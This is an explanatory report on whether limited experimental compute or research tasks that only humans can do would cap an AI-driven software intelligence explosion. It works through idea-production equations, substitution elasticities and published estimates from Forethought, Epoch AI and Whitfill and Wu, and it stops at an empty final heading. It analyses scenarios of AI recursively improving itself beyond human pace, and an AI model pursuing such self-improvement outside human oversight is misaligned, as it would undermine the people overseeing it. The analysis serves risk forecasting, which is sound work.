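# Compute and hard-to-automate research tasks as limits on AI self-improvement

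## How AI research is done and what it uses

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable, or of making a given capability cheaper to build and run. Developers can use more computing power or improve the software, which includes a model's design, the way it learns, its training data and the tools around it. Until recently, people did nearly all the software work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If AI systems came to do the rest, each generation could help build a better successor.

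Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines how far AI self-improvement could go. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating on its own, rather than speeding up once, while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. This could be prevented if there is too little computing power for experiments, or if people still have to do some of the research tasks.

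### One idea, from hypothesis to released model

A modern language model is a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running signal, the residual stream, that passes up through the stack. The idea behind hyper-connections was to widen this stream into several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them at every layer. Forming a hypothesis like this takes little besides research labour, which is done by people or, increasingly, by AI systems running on inference compute (computing power used to run finished models).

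Turning the hypothesis into code uses the same two inputs, and the balance between them has shifted fastest at this step. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take this growth as a sign of how much more AI now contributes.

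Researchers then do small trial runs, which use data and experimental compute (computing power for testing ideas and training models that won't be released). For example, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) describes trials of Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, on a model of about 100 million parameters and a corpus of 10 billion tokens, or word fragments. The team tried seven learning rates for each amount of data, kept the best result, and fitted a curve to these results to show how the error falls as data grows. Muon's curve fell more steeply than an older method's. One run through the whole corpus takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

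Debugging follows, because ideas that help small models often break in larger ones. Hyper-connections improved performance, but *mHC* (2025) reports that because the learned mixing was unconstrained, the signal could diverge across many layers, which made training unstable and hindered scaling. The fix was to require each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with every row and every column summing to one, so that mixing takes weighted averages. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so the constraint still holds across many layers. The team also had to rework the infrastructure to keep the added overhead negligible. This work took skilled labour, along with experimental compute to check that the fix worked.

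Muon also needed repairs. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the researchers who scaled it up added a term that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step and adjusted the size of the updates. They then trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens and released it. The raw scores a model uses to weigh earlier words against each other could also grow until training became unstable, so engineers devised a clipping rule to stop the growth. It took an experiment, reported in *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), to find that the scores did not grow in one later fine-tuning setting and that the rule was unnecessary there.

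Developers test an idea at a larger scale before using it in a flagship model. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes tests of Muon on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion and 1 trillion tokens respectively. The tests were at a scale of roughly 5 × 10²² operations, about 8,000 times the small run above. Muon matched or beat the standard method, though one component of the architecture trained better with the standard one.

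The last step is the final training run of a model for release, which uses training compute and a great deal of data. A repaired version of hyper-connections reached this step as part of the design of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Final runs are the visible part of the work, but they apparently use less compute than experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. A company can largely move its chips between these uses, so running automated researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

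### The feedback loop and its opponent

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a model needs to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms can increase the supply of AI research labour by letting the same chips run more copies of an automated researcher, or by letting the same training compute produce a more capable one. More research labour in turn produces better algorithms, creating a feedback loop.

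AI could supply the labour of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, and they treat such a run as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. This assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's models, and Forethought points out that the first ones might need more. If a system needs thousands of seconds of processing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

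Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against the feedback loop in AI self-improvement. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, and in fields from computer hardware to agriculture, keeping up a steady rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Forethought uses a toy model to show how these two effects compete. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second then needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second needs three papers,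 which two researchers write in a month and a half. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in the model an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total.

### The idea-production equation

Economists write the same contest as an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work on growth in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data:

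$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology (in this case algorithmic efficiency), E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress increases with effort at a given moment. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. The exponent β determines how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, constant effort sustains a constant percentage growth rate, while at β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate from the same effort.

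The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When effort (E) grows at a steady exponential rate, efficiency (A) grows r times as fast.

So long as a fixed number of people do the research, no positive β allows acceleration, whatever r may be: E stays put, A rises, and the growth rate falls. The case changes if AI does all the research labour. Chan and colleagues then set E proportional to A, on the reasoning that twice the efficiency supplies twice the effective researchers. (They concede that this is questionable where the gains take the form of smarter systems and not more of them.) Substituting into the equation gives

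$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. The growth rate now rises with A if λ exceeds β, which is to say if r is above 1. At r = 1 it stays level, and below 1 it declines. The table takes λ = 1 and a first doubling of one month, and follows a calculation in Forethought.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
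| 0.7 | 35% longer | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

Even in the fade-out case, progress is fast at first, with five doublings (a 32-fold gain) in about ten months. The bottom row would reach infinite efficiency in under three months, which is impossible, so r must drop below 1 before efficiency reaches the physical limits of the hardware. Nobody knows how far off those limits are.

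Forethought draws on Epoch AI's estimates of r, which are 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and between 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole. They then lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and a software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth.

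Chan and colleagues use later estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers immediately more than doubles the pace, whereas studies of research in general find strong diminishing returns to adding people. Setting λ to 1 and leaving r unchanged lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the odd λ matters less than the value of r. The evidence on r is thin, since the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields reach below 1.

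### Complements and substitutes

In the equation, research effort is a single quantity, but the hyper-connections story involved several inputs. Whether plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is roughly the percentage by which a cost-conscious user changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

Below 1 the inputs are complements. Delivery vans and drivers are an everyday case, since a firm with ten vans and a thousand drivers can still send out only ten vans at a time. Above 1 they are substitutes, as a dishwasher and a person at the sink are in a restaurant kitchen. The usual formula for output Y from inputs X₁ and X₂ is the constant-elasticity (CES) function, so called because σ stays the same however much of each input there is:

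$$Y = \left[a\,X_1^{\rho} + (1-a)\,X_2^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first input. Take equal weights and one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output, and then raise the first input a thousandfold. At σ = 2, output rises to about 266. At σ = 0.5 it rises to just under 2, and no further amount of the first input will push it past 2. (At exactly σ = 1 the formula becomes a product of powers, and output rises about 32-fold.)

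### The two arguments

Both arguments for a limit on self-improvement are consistent with the idea-production equation, and even with an r above 1. In both arguments, research effort stops growing in proportion to A as AI improves.

The compute argument runs as follows.

1. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute.
2. Research labour and experimental compute are complements, so beyond some point no amount of thinking replaces another run.
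3. In a software intelligence explosion AI labour multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed, and better algorithms do not make informative experiments cheap fast enough to compensate.
4. Therefore experimental compute comes to limit research, further AI labour adds little, and the acceleration stalls.

The human-task argument starts from the fact that AI is better at some tasks than others. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. According to measurements that Chan and colleagues cite, the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this trend continues, it would reach several months by mid-2028. The trend describes only the tasks tested, and research may include others that take longer to automate.

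1. Some research tasks are human-only: AI cannot yet do them, and people must.
2. A research project needs all of its tasks, and more output on one does not make up for a lack of another.
3. The supply of human researchers does not grow as AI improves.
4. Therefore, as AI speeds up everything else, the human-only tasks take a growing share of the time and in the end set the pace of the whole.

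## How a fixed supply of compute could cap research progress

The compute argument starts from the claim that better algorithms take experiments and experiments take compute. Company accounts give some idea of how much.

### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, using press reports of documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, but the accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and so counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip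 per hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give about $400 million, most of the roughly $500 million for all the final runs.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", but the guess about accounting matters little, because even if the true total were $4 billion, final runs would take only about an eighth of it. The 90% not spent on final runs is an upper limit on experimental compute, since it also covers the generation of synthetic training data.

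Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from a single video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only guess within a factor of ten. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers debug or wait between runs.

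*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) directly measured chip time for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Development, meaning trial runs, failed runs and searches for good settings, took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82%. The share was about half in an earlier project that concentrated on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Olmo 3 went through several more stages, each with its own choices to test and a fairly short final run. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining, over 90% in reinforcement learning (where the model learns from rewards for correct answers), and 97.5% in the stage where the team adjusted the mix of training data.

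The objection depends on the claim that extra thought could never replace experiments. That doesn't follow just because companies evidently find experiments worth buying at today's prices.

The objection also assumes a fixed stock of chips, whereas companies have been expanding theirs rapidly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, hold the stock fixed because they are asking what happens shortly after AI can do all the research labour, before new chips could make much difference.

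### The objection and its ceiling

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, sets out an intuitive form of the objection and an economic one. The intuitive form is that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers need experiments to find out what works. They can make better use of their chips up to a point, but beyond it, adding automated researchers only lengthens the queue of experiments. Perfectly optimised experiments might still allow very fast progress, but the sceptic argues that the pace couldn't last, because ideas get harder to find and each further improvement takes more experiments than the last, while the number of chips stays fixed.

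The economic form of the argument uses the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula to quantify how far research labour can substitute for compute. The inputs are experimental compute K and research labour L, and the output is the pace of software progress Y.

Set today's pace and today's amounts of both inputs to 1, then keep K at 1 and let L grow. If the inputs are complements, σ is below 1 and ρ is negative, so the term L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the compute term remains, and the pace approaches

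$$Y_{\max} = a^{1/\rho}$$

where a is the weight on compute. With a weight of 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. A laboratory with unlimited and arbitrarily clever researchers would then progress 32 times faster than today and no faster. At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7.

Davidson assumes a weight of 0.5 throughout, but the weight can also be estimated from spending. A company that gets the most progress for its money spends until an extra dollar on compute brings as much progress as an extra dollar on staff. With today's inputs set to 1, the weight on compute then equals compute's share of research spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion. Staff and all other costs, excluding the compute that serves customers, came to $2.9 billion, so compute's share was 59%. The share is 75% at MiniMax, which spent $142 million on research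 compute and $48 million on staff, and 72% at Z.ai. These weights are rough, because the staff costs include people who do no research and the compute includes final training runs, but the ceiling depends a good deal on them.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling at compute weight 0.5 | At 0.59 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 196 | 18 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 14 | 4.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
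| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The value of ρ matters even more. Epoch AI's researchers knew of no good estimate for AI research when they raised the objection. In a passage Davidson quotes, they borrowed σ = 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of how easily US manufacturers replace labour with capital. They reasoned that complements are common elsewhere in the economy, and that this should carry some weight when direct evidence is missing. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to ρ = −0.43 and, at equal weights, a ceiling of about 5.

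They concluded that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell where this figure came from. It doesn't follow from a ceiling on research speed alone, since a laboratory working at five times today's pace would reach a tenfold gain sooner than one working at today's. The argument also has to assume that ideas get harder to find, so that once research effort is stuck at its ceiling, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before.

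Later theoretical work does not settle whether a fixed supply of compute could cap research progress. Cunningham and colleagues say experimental compute could be a bottleneck if it strongly complements the capabilities of the models doing the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only AI replacing human thinking and does not model limits on experimental compute.

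### Ways around the ceiling

Davidson thinks the ceiling for AI research is much higher than the factory figure implies, partly because researchers could run smaller experiments. The small trials of Muon took about one eight-thousandth of the arithmetic of the large ones, so the compute for one large run would be enough for thousands of small ones. But the problem with hyper-connections grew with the number of layers, and thousands of runs on shallow models might not have revealed it.

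The benefit of small runs also has a mathematical limit. Whitfill and Wu use x for the gain from extrapolation, so x is 1,000 if runs at a thousandth of full size are informative enough. A one-time increase in x raises the ceiling once, by the same factor. The ceiling keeps rising only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller runs.

Choosing experiments better has a similar limit. Researchers can get more out of the same chips by designing experiments carefully and stopping each run once its result is clear. Olmo 3 took 6.85 million chip-hours of development, which suggests plenty of room for savings. If nine tenths of those hours taught the team nothing, perfect foresight would raise the yield tenfold but no further, because no waste would remain.

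A tenfold gain would still exceed some of the ceilings in the table. Davidson also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who compared a company where every researcher is only as good as the median employee with one where every researcher is as good as the top employee. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times faster. Real companies already employ some top researchers, so the gain over today's pace would presumably be smaller, and the guess is compatible with a ceiling of 5.7. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they take researchers' ability into account. The manufacturing estimates are based on the number of workers and leave out how clever or fast they are.

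Some improvements need few large experiments. To show that a program does the same calculation faster, researchers need only time it and check its output, which takes little compute compared with a training run. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%. Davidson adds better scaffolding (the software around a finished model that lets it plan and use tools) and models that help produce their own training data. He thinks the CES formula is wrong to treat research as limited by its weakest part, because a laboratory needs only one route to progress that works.

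The Olmo 3 figures make improving the data look less promising, since the team spent nearly all the compute of its data-mixing stage on development, although the short final runs inflate that share. Making code faster also stops helping once the chips are always busy and do no unnecessary work. To avoid the compute limit for long, a laboratory would need a method that keeps yielding improvements without large experiments, and none of these examples clearly does that.

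Davidson's case against the manufacturing data is stronger. In studies of σ, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range. Most studies also cover short periods, and estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1 over longer ones. Davidson explains this with the economist Charles Jones's suggestion that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Millions of fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. But firms often adapt by buying different machines, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't do, and developing a new way of doing research may itself require experiments.

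Without the manufacturing figure, σ is unknown and could be above or below 0.7. Davidson reaches a higher value by judging the ceilings directly. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This relies on his judgement of how high the ceiling is, which is the point in dispute, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low one.

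Davidson also holds that the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the formula with equal weights, the gap is already considerable when labour has grown 1,000-fold, which speeds up progress 32-fold at ρ = 0 and about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2. At 100,000-fold, the speed-ups are 316-fold and 20-fold. Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, which he defines as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year on fixed hardware.

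### Whether today's balance of inputs is special

Setting both inputs to 1 today, with equal weights, assumes that labour and compute currently limit progress equally. Critics of the formula show how much this assumption matters by imagining Bob, the only AI researcher in a world with as many chips as ours. He is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob sets his own inputs to 1 and uses ρ = −0.4, he will conclude that even billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress less than sixfold. Yet actual AI companies, with thousands of faster-thinking people, surely make progress far more than six times faster than Bob would.

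A defender of the formula can answer that Bob has picked the wrong weights. Most of his chips would be idle, so he would pay nothing for more of them and a great deal for a colleague. Today's companies pay heavily for both chips and labour, which suggests that neither is yet a hard limit. This answer defends the formula for the present, but it implies that today's companies happen to be close to the point where extra labour stops helping.

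Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, explore the same idea by comparing three imaginary companies. NormalCorp has 4,000 staff, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total compute but only a week and 800 staff, none of them better than the median at a leading laboratory today. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers who fit fifty years of work into the year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of its year. They argue that if losing that much labour slows progress by a factor of ten, gaining at least as much should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a factor of 20.

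The inference holds only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and with complements they aren't. If slower thinking counts the same as fewer people, and differences in ability are ignored, SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the formula makes SlowCorp about 57 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp only 5 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water ruins the crop and a hundred times the water adds little. SlowCorp would also suffer from using research methods that suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had slow staff would have found other methods, such as leaving more of the search to automated trial and error.

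Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the wheat field is a good guide, because the balance between the inputs has already shifted so far. Research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the modern AI boom. If research labour grew a thousandfold over the same period, compute per unit of labour rose about ten-thousandfold. If ρ is again −0.4 and a 1% increase in either input helps equally today, then in 2012 a 1% increase in labour would have helped only a fortieth as much as a 1% increase in compute. Doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2%, which is hard to believe, so the plain formula with a low σ looks wrong.

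One reply to *Slow corporations* is that this history is about the wrong input. On this view, progress is limited by the number of experiments close in size to the largest models of the time, and that number has not grown over the period. If researchers had received all the extra compute since 2012 but had never been allowed a run larger than AlexNet, the extra compute might well have stopped helping.

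### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for explosive growth if AI can do all the research labour and compute stays fixed. These conditions can be written in terms of the idea-production equation, where r is the returns to research and β is how fast ideas get harder to find.

| Substitution between compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
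|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | r above 1/(1 − a), where a is the weight on compute |
| σ below 1 | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

In the middle row, a weight of 0.5 requires r above 2. Eth and Davidson halve their estimate of r, which has the same effect. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the weight at about two thirds, which divides the returns by three and leaves them below 1. The condition in the bottom row is much harder to meet. With σ below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more AI researchers can't raise, so growth speeds up without limit only if each improvement makes the next one easier. But then a fixed team of people would set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

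Davidson argues that the supply of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency A. In Whitfill and Wu's model, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so effort also grows in proportion to A. The condition is then r above 1 again, whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

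This holds only if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labour. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that software progress might not much reduce the compute that experiments need. Automated researchers run on finished models, whereas many experiments train new ones, and a method that saves compute on one may save little on the other. Suppose the number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run grows only as A to the power k, with k below 1. When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input limits progress, and the condition becomes k × r above 1. With r at 1.5, the compute needed per experiment would have to fall at more than two thirds of the rate at which efficiency improves. Partial gains can therefore be enough, but they require a higher r.

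The sceptic can answer that low-compute experiments on models of a fixed capability soon lose their value, and that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, for instance those that use at least 1% of the compute of the laboratory's largest training run. Whitfill and Wu measure this number by the ratio of research compute to training compute, multiplied by the extrapolation factor x. Better algorithms make both kinds of compute go further by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. A laboratory whose research compute equals that of its largest run can do 100 experiments at the 1% scale. After a tenfold gain in efficiency it can still do 100, each on a more capable model than before. It could do 1,000 if it kept its best model at the old capability and trained it with a tenth of the compute, but this would work only as long as lessons from the old capability level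 still applied to better models.

Davidson disputes the near-frontier view, arguing that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the laboratory's compute, which amounts to a steadily rising x. He adds that if the view were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress has not slowed.

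That fall is in the world total, however, and an individual laboratory may have seen none of it. A laboratory that now spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size if its research budget has grown in proportion. The two Olmo projects support this. In the earlier one, development used about as much compute as the final runs, and for Olmo 3's pretraining alone it used more than twice as much. If progress depends on what each laboratory can test for itself, steady progress over the decade is compatible with a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ also depends on which input they use. They find substitutes when they count raw compute and complements when they count near-frontier experiments.

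## Measuring how far researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research from how much compute AI companies bought and how many researchers they hired as prices changed. Compute has become far cheaper per calculation, while researchers have not. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, that ratio should have changed little.

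### How prices reveal σ

The method assumes that a company picks the cheapest mix of experimental compute K and research labour L that gives it the research effort it wants. With w for the cost of labour and p for the price of compute, the CES formula implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \sigma\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where a is the weight on compute. The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line relating compute per researcher to the relative price, both in logarithms. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay level. At σ = 2, the company ends up with four times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill doubles relative to its payroll. At σ = 0.5, compute per researcher rises by only 41%, and the compute bill falls by 29% relative to payroll.

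The data, much of it guesswork, cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Each observation is one company in one year. There are 27 observations, although these dates imply 25.

| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Headcounts from PitchBook, a commercial database | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
| Wages | Company accounts for DeepMind to 2023 and OpenAI to 2018; otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
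| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates, added up over each company's models | A year without a major release matches the year before |
| Experimental compute | One third of training compute | The ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 holds for every company and year |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used | Rental prices reflect the cost of owning chips |

A constant error in any row, such as headcounts that are always double the true figure, shifts the line but doesn't change its slope, and Whitfill and Wu also let each company have its own constant. This matters because the compute estimates are much too low. They imply that OpenAI's experimental compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, but press reports put its research compute at $1 billion or more in 2024 alone.

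An error that changes over time biases the slope. Across the two Olmo projects, development's share of compute rose from about half to 82%. If that share also rose at the large companies, their experimental compute grew faster than the data show, and the estimate of σ from raw compute is too low.

### Two estimates that disagree

With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in the underlying data, the standard error rose to 0.66, but compute and labour still look like clear substitutes.

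The alternative replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments. The compute for one of these grows in proportion to the company's training compute T, so its price is proportional to p × T. Putting this number and this price into the same equation gives

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \text{constant}$$

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when the simulated data errors are included. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At σ = 0, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval just reaches 0.7, the manufacturing figure on which the original objection was based.

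The result flips because one version uses the price of raw compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. Suppose that over some years the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, wages stay level, and the largest models come to need a thousand times as much compute. A near-frontier experiment then costs a hundred times as much. Both versions use the same figure for a company's total compute spending, which at real companies grew faster than payroll. If compute became cheaper, its growing share of the budget means companies were substituting it for researchers, but if it became more expensive, they must have found it hard to do without, which makes it a complement.

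Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. Adding training compute to the equation changes the estimate of σ a great deal, which shouldn't happen if that version were right. But this is a weak test, because they measured experimental compute as a third of training compute. The same series therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits 98% of the variation. The fixed ratio also means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, and they concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

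Because experimental compute is tied to training compute in this way, relative prices can explain only the headcount. An estimate near zero means that, for a given size of training effort, headcounts barely responded to relative prices. That could be because researchers and experiments are complements, or because the headcounts include sales and product staff, whom a company hires for other reasons.

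Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on parts of the data and with other methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards, 16 observations | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024, 23 observations | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only, 11 observations | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
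| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Price ratio predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how closely the middle column matches the others. From 2020 onwards, σ is within one standard error of 1. With the other way of calculating compute prices, σ falls below 1 in both versions, making the inputs complements. Still, a σ of 0.89 is a mild limit, since with equal weights on the inputs it would cap research at over 300 times today's pace.

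### Doubts about the method

The third row of the table deals with the worry that AI tools had begun to do some of the research by 2024. The last row deals with the worry that if researchers became more productive, a company might both pay them more and give them more compute, which would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price ratio that they could predict from general wages in each company's area, which a single company hardly affects, and the estimates barely changed.

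Hiring costs are harder to account for. A company that doubles its staff in a year also has to train and manage the newcomers, so an extra researcher costs more than the wage, and the difference has probably grown as companies expanded faster. The price of compute also has hidden components, such as bulk discounts and deals like Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Including the previous year's headcount in the equation might correct for some of this.

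One critic rejects outright the assumption that AI companies minimise their costs. He guesses that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If so, a cost-minimising company would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips, but he estimated the actual ratio at 0.28. The gap is smaller with better figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7, which is still well below 2.5.

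Better algorithms also complicate the raw-compute estimate if they make experiments cheaper. Suppose the price of compute halves and compute per researcher rises sixfold, which gives σ = 2.58. If algorithms also become twice as efficient over the same period, the effective price falls to a quarter and effective compute per researcher rises twelvefold, so σ is 1.79. With steady trends, this correction moves an estimate above 1 closer to 1 but can't push it below 1.

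Even a perfect estimate from these companies would describe a narrow range of conditions and, like the manufacturing estimates, would leave out workers' speed and ability. The value of σ might also change as AI labour grows by several orders of magnitude. If it starts above 1 and falls as labour becomes abundant, progress could accelerate for a while and then stall.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a 2026 research note for METR, which measures AI capabilities, Whitfill and Cunningham say the evidence for a bottleneck in experiments or any other single input is not overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

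### What AI researchers expect

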